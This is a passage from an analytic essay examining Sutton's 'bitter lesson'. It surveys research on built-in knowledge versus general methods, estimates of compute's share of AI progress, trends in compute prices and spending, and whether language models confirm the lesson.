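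The general techniques usually helped more. Layer normalisation even reduced the critic's overestimation more than the methods designed to reduce it. Adding those methods to an agent that already used general techniques often made the agent perform worse. With normalisation and resets, a standard agent learned to make a simulated dog trot and run. Before this, the only agents to manage it from direct data on the body's positions and movements had also learned a model of their surroundings.

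The best technique varied with the task, however. Layer normalisation was essential for the dogs but did very poorly on tasks where a robot arm handles objects. The two-critic technique improved results on walking and running but worsened them on handling objects. A related technique, *spectral normalisation*, was among the weaker choices for the robot arm when the agent updated its networks twice per step of experience, but among the best at 16 updates per step. Anyone who tested on only one set of tasks, or at only one level of computation, could have recommended a technique that does poorly in other settings.

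Nauman and colleagues call their finding the bitter lesson of reinforcement learning, but it only partly matches Sutton's. The remedies that did worse contain no knowledge of dogs or robot arms and work on any problem that suits an actor-critic method, so by Sutton's standard they are general methods too. The study shows that an even more general fix can beat one aimed at a specific fault, and that researchers may have misdiagnosed the fault.

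### When built-in knowledge helped, stopped mattering or hurt

Built-in knowledge helped most reliably where data were scarce and had no easy substitute. Augmentation is often such a substitute, but in the rigid-body experiment it made up for missing data and still required more computation than a built-in symmetry. The advantage in computation lasted longest where the symmetry was exact, as in physics, and it should last longest of all where there are too many equivalent cases to show the network. Built-in knowledge of Go also reduced the computation KataGo needed, even though people invented Go and the program could generate unlimited data. Built-in knowledge can therefore still be useful when data are plentiful.

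Convolution stopped mattering under different conditions. Its assumptions hold for most photographs, so they did no visible harm, but they are simple and common enough that a network can learn them from a few hundred million examples. The same may be true of the physical rules that Kreiman and colleagues left out. Testing this would require comparing a well-tuned transformer with eSEN at several compute budgets, because two models that tie at one budget may differ at another.

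Where built-in assumptions did harm, the problem came more from a poor match with the task or design than from scale. Convolution hurt performance on language because it made distant passages hard to compare, and adding parameters did not fix this. Amino-acid frames made it harder for DeepMind to model other molecules, and the special remedies for critics hurt performance when a general technique had already fixed the problem. Each of these assumptions had been useful for an earlier task or design, so a researcher who inherits one has good reason to train a version without it, at more than one compute budget, before scaling up.

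## How much of AI progress is due to compute

Controlled experiments compare a few designs under chosen conditions, so researchers have to estimate compute's share of a whole field's progress from the systems people actually built. Those systems gained compute, data and better methods at the same time. Most researchers divide the credit between compute and *algorithmic progress*, meaning better methods that reach the same result with less compute.

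### Fitting a curve to past systems

The simplest approach is to pick a result and track how much compute it takes to match it. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown retrained 15 well-known image classifiers and found that by 2019 it took 1/44 as much compute to match AlexNet, a halving about every 16 months. But the answer depends on the target. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu estimated a halving time of 7.7 months for 60% accuracy on ImageNet and less than one month for 88%. An early design might need almost unlimited compute to reach a modern score, so a hard target makes new methods look very valuable.

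Erdil and Besiroglu therefore fitted a single formula to networks of every accuracy. Without its separate term for data, the formula is

score = constant + *a* × ln(compute) + *b* × year

The score is a transformed version of accuracy, *a* is the benefit of more compute and *b* is the benefit of a later publication date. Halving the compute lowers the score by *a* × ln 2, and waiting for better methods raises it by *b* each year. Their estimates were *a* = 0.154 and *b* = 0.159, so the compute needed for the same score halves in

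(*a* ÷ *b*) × ln 2 = (0.154 ÷ 0.159) × 0.693 ≈ 0.67 years

or about eight months. At that rate, a network from 2016 would need about a sixtieth of the compute of an equally accurate one from 2012. Erdil and Besiroglu's headline figure is nine months, which they got by refitting the formula to many random resamples of the data. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 25 months.

This formula measures methods only indirectly, through a date term that includes any improvement over time that the researchers did not count as compute or data.

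The credit each factor gets for an improvement can depend on which is counted first. In an invented example, a program scores 60. More compute alone would raise the score to 70, a better method alone would raise it to 68, and both together would raise it to 86. If compute is counted first, it adds 10 points and the method adds 16. If the method is counted first, it adds 8 and compute adds 18. The *Shapley value* averages over the possible orders, which gives 14 points to compute and 12 to the method. Eight of the 26 points appear only when both are present, and the average splits them equally, which is a reasonable convention but does not show which factor was responsible.

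### Chess, weather and oil wells

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, used a simpler formula with no date term. They collected records from five fields and measured how closely performance followed the logarithm of compute.

| Field | Data points | Gain from ten times the compute | Variation that compute explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% |
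| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Temperature forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | 18 to 22 | Error smaller by about 0.3°F | 73% to 94% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| BP's exploratory offshore wells | 33 | Success rate higher by 43 percentage points | 85%, after removing the trend over time |

In all five fields, steady improvement required exponentially more compute, as Sutton's argument would suggest. In chess, the gain was about 73 rating points per doubling of compute, which is between the gains for Belle, an early chess machine, and for Fritz at its greatest depth.

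The last column is easy to misread because two quantities that both rise for sixty years will follow each other closely whatever the cause. Without a date term, gains from better methods that arrived alongside faster computers count as gains from compute. The five protein programs, for example, include AlphaFold 1 and AlphaFold 2, which differ greatly in design. Thompson and colleagues also measured a chess program's compute by the positions it examined per second, so more efficient code counts as more compute. They accept that their figures implicitly include the changes in algorithms needed to use the extra computing power.

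Thompson and colleagues argue that compute causes the improvement, and cite direct tests by engineers as evidence. The US weather agency, for instance, runs a forecast for longer than normal to see whether a faster computer would help. Such tests are good evidence that compute matters, but they can't establish that it accounts for 88% of progress in chess.

A cleaner method is to run old programs on new computers and new programs on old ones, which changes one factor at a time. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a 2022 chess study of this general kind, which held processor speed fixed and found hardware about twice as important as software. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar experiment with programs that search for a way to make a logical formula true. Programs from 2019 running on computers from 1999 solved about as many problems as programs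 from the early 2000s running on computers from 2019, so in that field two decades of better methods helped about as much as two decades of better hardware.

### Images and language

Erdil and Besiroglu found that better methods and compute contributed roughly equally to progress in image classification too. Across pairs of well-known networks, methods accounted for 25% to 70% of the improvement and compute for 30% to 55%. Methods mattered more in the early years. They accounted for 71% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101, two networks trained on the same amount of data, but 25% of the improvement from ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L, a later network trained on many more photographs. Compute accounted for 50% of that later improvement and extra data for the remaining 25%.

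Ho and colleagues applied a similar approach to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They measured how well each predicted text from Wikipedia or from Penn Treebank, a standard collection. Their formula for the error is

error = *A* ÷ *N*^α + *B* ÷ *D*^β

where *N* is the effective number of parameters and *D* is the effective amount of training text. Both effective amounts grow exponentially with the publication date, even when the real amounts stay the same. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times text, so the two growth rates add up. If effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective text every 12, for example, effective compute would double every 8, because 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8.

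Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. They calculate that from 2014 to 2023 better methods improved results as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, while actual compute grew about a millionfold. By their Shapley calculation, scaling up models and data contributed 60% to 95% of the improvement, and better methods contributed the rest.

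These large totals are very sensitive to the estimated halving time. Over ten years, a halving time of 14.3 months multiplies efficiency by about 340, while one of 4.5 months multiplies it by about 100 million. Ho and colleagues also point out that no pair of models in their data shows a gain close to 22,000-fold. Nobody trained a 2014 design with enough compute to match a model from 2023.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

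Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They removed improvements one at a time from a small modern transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same error. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate results predicted a 21.7-fold gain over an LSTM, the older kind of language network, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. Combining gains from different papers can therefore exaggerate progress.

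The missing gain seems to come from scale. When Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, the transformer needed 1/8 as much compute to reach an easy target and 1/29 as much to reach a harder one. Undoing the main improvements to the transformer since 2017 hardly changed the slope of its curve. The researchers then extended the curves to the compute of a large 2023 model, and estimated three gains at that scale:

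- The switch from LSTMs to early transformers was worth a factor of 352.
- A better division of compute between model size and training text was worth 3.7. Developers had been following a rule from 2020 that called for too little text, which DeepMind researchers corrected in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla.
- The other improvements together were worth 2.6.

The gains from these changes multiply to a factor of about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that comes from the first two, whose benefit grows with compute. For a model trained with only 10¹⁶ FLOP, better methods might have given a factor of 20 over the decade, less than the factor of 32 that Moore's law would provide.

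The extrapolation is very long. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Ho (2026), in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, noted that the paper's first version extended its results across about five orders of magnitude. There is also little research on how best to scale LSTMs, so a better-tuned one might narrow the gap. But the general finding agrees with the language experiments of Tay and colleagues, in which designs that performed similarly at a small size differed more in performance as they grew.

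If the finding is right, the usual formula counts some of the gains from compute as gains from better methods. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, illustrates this with a thought experiment. Suppose everyone switches to transformers in 2018 and then only makes the models bigger until 2025. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows tenfold with size, the formula counts that as a further tenfold gain from better methods, about 39% a year, even though the method hasn't changed since 2018.

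The measured rate also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that use *mixture of experts*, a design that activates only part of the network for each piece of text. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but they are always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so the growth rate against that baseline is zero.

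### Estimates from 2026

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and separated the effects of compute, release date and developer. Improvements shared across the field had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute over the period, while compute at the frontier grew about 5,000-fold. Compute explained 77% of the best model's performance at the start and 88% at the end.

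Below the frontier, methods mattered much more. The least compute a major developer used to reach a modest score fell 50-fold. Across all 809 models, compute explained only about a third of the differences in performance.

The study's frontier comparison starts with Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period of the data, although OpenAI had already released the stronger GPT-4. Compute at the real frontier therefore probably grew less than the study suggests.

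In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined published model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years, and trained small models on the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The newest design with the newest text was about 15 times as efficient as the oldest pair, a gain of 1.57 times a year, rather than the 44 times that multiplying the two factors would give. Patel and Han think the designs mainly contributed by making very large training runs possible, which a small experiment cannot measure.

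In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach (2026) got almost the same yearly rate from a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The contest keeps the text and the model size fixed, so this rate excludes gains from better data. Gundlach doubts that data quality explains most progress, and suspects that better text of the same quantity contributed only a factor of two to four. He thinks developers also learned to use text more efficiently, for example by training on a large collection once instead of a small one many times.

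Estimates for the most recent models are far higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) tracked the least compute any developer had used to match an existing level of ability.

| Source | What it covers | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image classifiers since 2012 | 2.5 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Language models, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7 times |
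| Gundlach and colleagues | Large language models, 2012 to 2023, by extrapolation | 2.1 times |
| Mertens and colleagues | Improvements shared by all developers, 2022 to 2025 | About 3.5 times |
| Patel and Han | Small models, better designs and text, 2019 to 2025 | 1.57 times |
| Gundlach | Small models, same text, 2019 to 2026 | 1.6 times |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, 2023 to 2025 | 16 to 60 times |
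| Epoch AI | Ho's best guess for all training | 10 times, probably 2 to 50 |

The low figures come from small models and public methods, while the high ones cover recent commercial models, including the further training developers do after a model has learned to predict text. The two sets of figures measure different things, so averaging them would make little sense.

### Why the division is not clean

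The transformer is the clearest example of why the contributions of ideas and compute are hard to separate. It supports the view that ideas drive progress, since people invented it and it may have reduced the compute needed by a factor of several hundred. But it saved that much only because compute had grown, as Sutton's argument would suggest. A Shapley calculation can assign credit to each only by splitting the gain they produced together.

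Finding better methods also takes compute. Ho's review for Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A laboratory without enough compute for large tests can't tell which ideas will still work at large scale. The mistake that Chinchilla corrected took a lot of compute to find because it made little difference until models were large. Some of the progress that researchers credit to better methods is therefore a delayed result of more compute, as it was when faster workstations let speech researchers run a large experiment overnight.

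In *distillation*, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with about 3% of its training compute. Analysts usually count only the small model's compute, so the saving looks like the result of a better method, even though the larger model had to be trained first. This may help explain why the estimates for catching up are so high.

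Gains from better software can also be mistaken for gains from compute. When a company buys more chips, the connections between them can become a bottleneck, so that the chips do useful work, say, 40% of the time instead of 60%. If engineers restore the 60% by writing better software, an outsider sees only that compute grew.

Ho and colleagues cannot distinguish the effect of better text from that of better use of the same text. The number of researchers also grew quickly over the same years. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites headcount growth at AI laboratories of roughly 140% a year since ChatGPT. A formula with only a date term can't show whether methods improved because time passed or because many more people worked on them. The effects of methods, compute and researchers are also hard to separate because a promising method attracts money for compute,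 and the results then attract money for researchers.

Some laboratories also have better methods than others, but the formula that Ho and colleagues used assumes that everyone's are equally good at any given date. In his later review, Ho reports Parker Whitfill's criticism that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate much too high or too low, perhaps by as much as a factor of nine. Ho calls the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Forecasters of AI progress still often multiply such rates by the growth in compute. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, arrives at about a tenfold yearly increase in effective compute.

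### What the numbers say about Sutton's claims

These studies mainly test Sutton's causal claim, and they support part of it. Compute was probably the largest single contributor to better language models, and about as important as better methods in image classification. But Sutton attributes progress to *cheaper* computation, while the studies count all computation, including what companies got by spending more.

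The studies also don't compare systems built on human knowledge, which lose in Sutton's account, with the systems that overtook them. All the image classifiers and almost all the language models in the data are neural networks, so the results can show why later networks beat earlier ones, but not why networks beat systems that experts wrote by hand. The chess records include many programs with handmade evaluation functions, but Thompson and colleagues did not separate the programs by how much chess knowledge they contained.

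Most importantly, algorithmic progress can come from general methods rather than domain knowledge, so critics of Sutton can't cite the factor of 22,000 as evidence for building in expertise. The transformer works on text, photographs and molecules, and Chinchilla's rule for dividing compute contains no facts about grammar. People had to discover both, as Brooks would emphasise, but both are general methods of the kind Sutton wants people to look for.

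The total probably still includes some domain knowledge. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge objects to calling all progress not explained by compute "algorithmic progress". AI companies now spend billions of dollars a year on data from human experts, and a doctor who writes example answers to medical questions supplies medical knowledge. Other improvements in data need less expertise. For instance, the newest text collection in Patel and Han's experiment relies on a program that learned to predict which pages would improve a model.

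Separating the two would require sorting each improvement by whether it depends on knowledge of the task, as Wu did for KataGo. None of these studies does the same for language models.

These numbers don't test Sutton's historical and psychological claims, and they mostly don't test his advice either, because they leave out failed attempts. Gundlach says his team tested the improvements that had mattered most historically, which were in a sense already "Bitter Lesson–pilled". Ideas that stopped helping as models grew had mostly fallen out of use before anyone measured them.

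## Whether computation keeps getting cheaper

Sutton's explanation depends on the "continued exponentially falling cost per unit of computation". That price can keep falling for decades. Companies can also get more computation by spending more, but their spending cannot outgrow the economy forever.

### Brooks on chips and power

Three of the six objections in Brooks's 2019 reply to Sutton concerned cost and hardware. He wrote that, according to some computer architects, the doubling time for computation on a single chip was lengthening from one year to twenty. He also pointed out that *Dennard scaling* had broken down around 2006, so better performance now required more power.

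Dennard scaling takes its name from Robert Dennard, an IBM engineer who described it with colleagues in 1974. The power a transistor uses is roughly proportional to

capacitance × voltage² × switching frequency

Suppose engineers shrink a transistor to 70% of its former width and length and lower its voltage to 70%. Its capacitance falls to 70% and it can switch about 1.4 times as fast, so the power it uses falls to 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half. It takes up about half the area. A chip of the same size can therefore hold twice as many transistors and run them faster without producing more heat.

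In the mid-2000s engineers could no longer lower the voltage much, because transistors built for very low voltages leak too much current when they are off. If the voltage stays the same, a smaller transistor running at the higher speed its size allows uses as much power as the larger one did, so a chip with twice as many transistors uses twice the power. Chip makers responded by holding speeds roughly steady and adding processors that work in parallel. That suited neural networks, whose calculations are easy to split up.

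Brooks gave the example of self-driving cars, whose computers used about 2,500 watts, while a human brain uses 20. A reader replied that people take about 10,000 hours to master a skill, while a machine may train for only hours or days. By Brooks's figures, a brain uses 200 kilowatt-hours in 10,000 hours, as much as the car's computer uses in 80 hours. Brooks answered that children learn many concepts in seconds. His original point also concerned running a trained system on a small robot, where power is limited at every moment.

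Brooks also objected that engineers were saving power by designing special chips for trained networks. He thought this would lock hardware into particular network designs, so each new problem would need new chips.

The forecast about chips has been inaccurate for AI hardware. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources used in AI, Nvidia's GB300 chip delivers about 200 times the performance of the P100 from 2016, a doubling about every 14 months over nine years. The twenty-year figure probably described general-purpose processors. AI also did not need a new chip for each new problem. DeepMind trained AlphaZero on the same kind of Google chip for chess, shogi and Go, and a later version of that chip trained both convolutional networks and transformers.

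Brooks was right that power would become a problem. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI tripled its data centres' electrical capacity in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing capacity grew about fourfold a year. This implies that each watt did about a third more computation every year. Brooks compared a self-driving car's computers with a human brain, which uses 125 times less power. At that rate of improvement, closing the gap would take about 17 years.

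### Expensive improvements and lucky ideas

Falling prices help less if each improvement takes far more computation than the last. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues concluded in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) that progress was becoming infeasible because deep learning's computational requirements were growing faster than hardware improved. In the rigid-body experiment by Brehmer and colleagues, for example, an ordinary transformer needed about 13 times as much computation to halve its error. If the computation a dollar buys grows by 49% a year, a researcher with a fixed budget must wait more than six years to afford that increase. In the molecular experiments, the unconstrained network needed 132 times as much, which the same researcher could afford after about twelve years.

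In an online discussion of the 2020 paper, the writer Gwern Branwen complained that it ignored existing research on how performance scales. A defender replied that the paper's tables included several of the studies Branwen listed, but he was not persuaded. The paper's warning has so far been wrong about the largest companies, which paid for more computation, but it fits a university department with a fixed budget much better.

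Cheap computation also does not help every method equally, as Sara Hooker, a former Google researcher, argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). MBI Deep Dives' *Scaling Law Skepticism* summarises her view that progress often depends on which ideas run best on the available hardware, not on which are scientifically best. AlexNet fits this argument, because its basic design was decades old but won only with the help of graphics cards made for video games.

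The hardware lottery complicates Sutton's idea of a general method. The price of computation fell fastest for the large, regular multiplications that graphics processors do well, so methods built from those operations gained most. Equivariant networks, for example, could take up to ten times as long to train as expected from their nominal operation counts. A general method may therefore beat a specialised one partly because chip designers and programmers have spent years making the general one fast. Such wins still support Sutton's historical claim, but they are weaker evidence that the losing idea was bad.

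### Four quantities that people confuse

*Transistor density*, the subject of Moore's law, is the number of transistors in a given area of chip. *Price-performance* is how much computation a dollar buys. *Spending* is how many dollars go into chips or training. *Total compute* is the result:

total compute = spending × price-performance

Price-performance depends on chip design, manufacturing costs and the seller's profit as well as density. The GB300 is about 200 times as powerful as the P100 but costs about 5.5 times as much, so Epoch AI estimates that it delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar.

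Computation can also get cheaper without any technical advance if a seller accepts a lower profit. Epoch AI values Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, and by that measure one of the chips offers more than twice the performance per dollar of the average chip sold at the end of 2025. Part of the gap comes from the profit margin in Nvidia's prices.

### From Moore's law to larger budgets

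The compute used to train machine learning systems grew at about the same rate as Moore's law for most of the field's history. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated the training compute of 123 milestone systems and found that it doubled about every 21 months from 1952 to 2010. Falling prices can explain nearly all of that growth without a large rise in budgets, so Sutton's explanation fits these decades best. However, only 19 of the systems date from this period, and as milestones they may not have been typical. Moravec thought the typical AI program gained almost no computing power between 1960 and 1990.

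After 2010 the doubling time for training compute fell to about six months. OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) found that compute for the largest training runs grew even faster, doubling every 3.4 months, or about tenfold a year. AlphaGo Zero used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet did five years earlier. If a dollar bought twice as much computation every two years, cheaper computation would explain a factor of about six, and other causes would explain the remaining factor of about 50,000. OpenAI attributed the growth mainly to researchers who found ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them.

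Sevilla and colleagues attributed OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time to mixing two trends. OpenAI had fitted a single line to only 15 systems. In Sevilla and colleagues' larger dataset, a separate group of very large models appeared in late 2015 with AlphaGo. These models used 10 to 100 times more training compute than the existing trend predicted, and the group's compute then doubled about every ten months. Fitting one line through ordinary models and then large ones makes this one-off jump look like continuous growth. But the large group contains only 16 systems, which the researchers selected after seeing the data, and they were not confident that the models should be divided this way.

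OpenAI thought in 2018 that the limits were far away, because the largest runs used hardware worth a few million dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. But if compute grows tenfold a year and price-performance doubles every two years, spending must grow about sevenfold a year, which takes it from $5 million to $1 trillion in just over six years. Carey asked that year, in *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018), where such fast growth would lead.

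Many people took the trend as a sign that very capable AI systems would arrive sooner, but Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, pointed out that the data could just as easily support the opposite conclusion. If recent successes took a 300,000-fold increase in compute, they are weak evidence of what researchers will achieve with the much smaller increases that cheaper chips alone provide.

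### How much came from cheaper computation

Epoch AI estimates that the compute in the largest training runs has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. It separates three causes: chips became 1.41 times as fast each year, developers used 1.69 times as many of them, and training runs lasted 1.53 times as long. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, faster chips contributed 27% of the growth, more chips 41% and longer runs 33%.

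A faster chip is not necessarily cheaper per unit of computation, so testing Sutton's explanation requires a price. The same group finds that price-performance improved by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, and the comparison of the GB300 with the P100 gives almost the same rate over nine years. If that rate applied throughout, training budgets must have grown by

4.17 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 2.8 times a year

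and the share of growth that came from cheaper computation is

ln 1.49 ÷ ln 4.17 = 0.40 ÷ 1.43 ≈ 28%

Over eight years, cheaper computation would multiply compute by about 24, and larger budgets would multiply it by about 3,800. Uncertainty in the price trend alone means that cheaper computation's share of the growth, measured on a log scale, could be between 22% and 35%. The calculation also estimates the hourly cost of using a chip from its purchase price, which ignores electricity and buildings.

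A second estimate, based on Epoch AI's quarterly figures for chip sales, covers all AI chips and not only those that companies use for training. The table compares the first and last quarters of each period, in constant 2025 dollars.

| Period | Spending on chips | Performance per dollar | Computing power sold | Share from cheaper computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 to early 2024 | 5.9 times | 1.03 times | 6.1 times | 2% |
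| Early 2024 to late 2025 | 2.7 times | 2.5 times | 6.6 times | 48% |
| Whole period | 16 times | 2.5 times | 40 times | 25% |

The share of growth that came from falling prices depends heavily on the dates. In the first year, companies bought far more chips at almost the same price per unit of computation. Nvidia's next generation of chips then made computation much cheaper, and falling prices contributed about half of the growth. Over the whole period they contributed about a quarter, close to the estimate for training runs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) also attributes the growth in training compute mainly to larger machines, some with more than 100,000 chips and hardware costs of billions of dollars.

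Computation has become cheaper, as Sutton said, but falling prices account for only about a quarter of the recent growth in compute. When his essay appeared in 2019, bigger budgets had already mattered more than falling prices for nearly a decade.

### The limits in 2026

Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from a peak of about sixfold in 2023. Growth shows signs of slowing further, but this may reflect a pause before Nvidia's next chips.

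Longer training runs cannot contribute much more. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and that developers will reach this limit around 2027. If run length stops growing while the other two trends continue, training compute will grow about 2.4-fold a year instead of about fourfold.

The big cloud companies still have money to spend, but further growth in their spending relies less on cash from their own operations and more on lenders and investors. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected that their capital spending would reach $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the five largest spenders were on course to invest more than their operating cash flow, starting in the third quarter of 2026.

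The leading AI developers have some room to increase their compute faster than the world's supply grows. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If they kept increasing their compute fourfold a year while the world's supply tripled each year, they would be using all of it in about five years.

Physical supply is a more immediate constraint. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that demand for running AI models appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. An AI chip needs fast memory and advanced packaging as well as a processor, so smaller transistors alone cannot end a shortage. A shortage could raise the price of computation for a time even while chips improve.

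Electricity supply may grow more slowly than chip production. AI computing already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, which Epoch AI compares to New York State's power use, and a new data centre can wait years for a grid connection. The International Energy Agency has projected that data centres will roughly double their electricity use by 2030. If AI computing capacity grew 2.5-fold a year and computation per watt rose by a third a year, AI's power use would rise about twelvefold in four years. That is hard to reconcile with the agency's projection, even though the projection also covers data centres that do other work.

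Counting operations may understate how quickly useful computation is growing. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Its index for agents also accounts for memory and communication between chips, which newer hardware has improved.

### Hooker on the slow death of scaling

Hooker made a different argument in a later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*. She thinks that even if computation stays cheap, using more of it in training no longer reliably improves performance. Llama-3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, outperforms the older Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. Aya 23 8B likewise outperforms BLOOM 176B. Dubach reports in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* that Hooker found the same pattern in two years of submissions to a public leaderboard.

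Hooker credits techniques that add little training compute, such as fine-tuning on instructions and distillation. She also argues that scaling laws reliably predict only how well a model predicts text during its initial training, not how well it does on practical tasks.

Her pairs of models show that parameter count is a poor guide to quality, but training compute also depends on the amount of text. Llama-3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon 180B on about 3.5 trillion, so Falcon had 22 times as many parameters but used only about five times as much training compute. Llama-3 also used a newer training recipe, so the comparison is good evidence of algorithmic progress. Finding out whether scale has stopped helping would require training a larger model with the newer recipe.

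Zhang, Jin and colleagues provide some of the best evidence against her in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026). They collected benchmark scores for thousands of models and estimated, for each level of initial training compute, the score that only the top 2% of models exceeded. This attainable score rose with compute and then levelled off. On four of the six benchmarks, curves fitted to earlier models still described later ones well. In mathematics, the attainable score at a given level of compute kept rising as methods improved.

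These results also explain why Hooker could find so many exceptions. Before further training, models with more compute often scored lower than models with less. The relationship was much more regular among the best models after further training, so compute seems to predict the best score developers can achieve better than it predicts a particular model's score. But taking compute into account reduced the error in predicting later models' scores only moderately, by about a fifth on one of two measures and by nearly two-fifths on the other.

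Another reply, in Beren Millidge's *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), is that "scaling" keeps changing its meaning. It has referred in turn to parameters, compute, data, reinforcement learning and the computation a model uses while answering. Hooker herself expects gains from the last of these. In that case, one way of using computation would be ending, which would fit Sutton's essay, because Sutton never says that the computation has to go into larger models.

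Hooker's doubts are strongest on financial grounds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says scaling laws have held across six orders of magnitude in model size but do not predict economic value. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though its technical improvements were in line with those laws.

### If budgets stop growing

Spending can outgrow the economy only for a limited time. The cloud companies are projected to spend $770 billion in 2026, about 0.6% of a world economy of roughly $120 trillion. Their spending has quadrupled in about three years, which is growth of about 60% a year. If it kept growing at that rate while the world economy grew 5% a year, including inflation, their spending would reach a tenth of world output in six to seven years.

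Growth may slow well before then, because companies spend in the hope of earning revenue. Nielsen quotes Branwen's description of OpenAI's strategy as a bet that scale would produce capabilities, which would bring in funding for more scale. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that if the revenue from scaling is bounded or grows too slowly, the largest developers' lead in compute may shrink. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* leaves open whether a shortage of capital would bring slower exponential growth or a collapse in investment.

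If budgets stopped growing, compute would still increase by about 49% a year at the current price trend. Getting ten times as much would take almost six years instead of about one and a half. In the hypothetical contest between two board-game programs, the general program starts 300 points behind. It would catch up in about three years if its compute grew 4.2-fold a year, but would need 16 years if the growth came only from better price-performance.

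Sutton's lesson would still hold if spending stopped growing, but experts' knowledge would stay useful for much longer. Many researchers are already in that position because their budgets never grew like those of the large companies. Brooks objected in 2019 that learning everything was making AI research too expensive for individuals and even large university departments. How much more computation these researchers can buy depends mainly on how fast prices fall, and shortages can push prices back up.

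The price trend will probably weaken too. Nielsen expected Moore's law to decline gradually and the lesson to lose force with it, but he guessed that computation per dollar could still improve a millionfold over the next few decades. At 49% a year, that would take about 35 years. If the improvement stopped, general methods would still lead in the fields where they are already ahead. Stockfish's developers, for example, would have no reason to restore their handwritten evaluation formula. The halt would affect fields where experts are still ahead and general methods need much more computation to catch up.

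## Whether language models confirm the lesson

Many of the researchers who spent those budgets on large language models thought they were following Sutton's advice. Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI, writes in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025) that the essay has become "a bit of biblical text" among people who build the leading models. He says they ask whether an idea is "bitter lesson pilled", meaning that it will automatically benefit from added computation. They take it for granted that language models pass this test, but Sutton does not.

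Whether language models confirm the lesson depends on what they are compared with. Language processing long relied on hand-written rules, and networks that learn from text have outperformed them. Sutton agrees, and told Patel that the "weak methods", an old name for search and learning, had "totally won", and that he found the success of language models surprising but gratifying for that reason. His doubts are about how language models compare with systems that learn from their own experience, a comparison that has hardly begun.

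### What Sutton has said since 2025

Sutton and David Silver, a former student of his who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, described this second contest in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argued that imitating people makes a system competent at many things but probably can't make it superhuman at many of the important ones. They thought that in mathematics, coding and science, developers had used up most of the human data that could improve a strong system, or soon would. New theorems and inventions are not in existing human data. A fixed procedure for generating synthetic data would not help for long either, because a stronger agent would outgrow it.

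Silver and Sutton wanted agents to produce their own data by acting and observing the results. Their example was DeepMind's AlphaProof, which achieved a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs.

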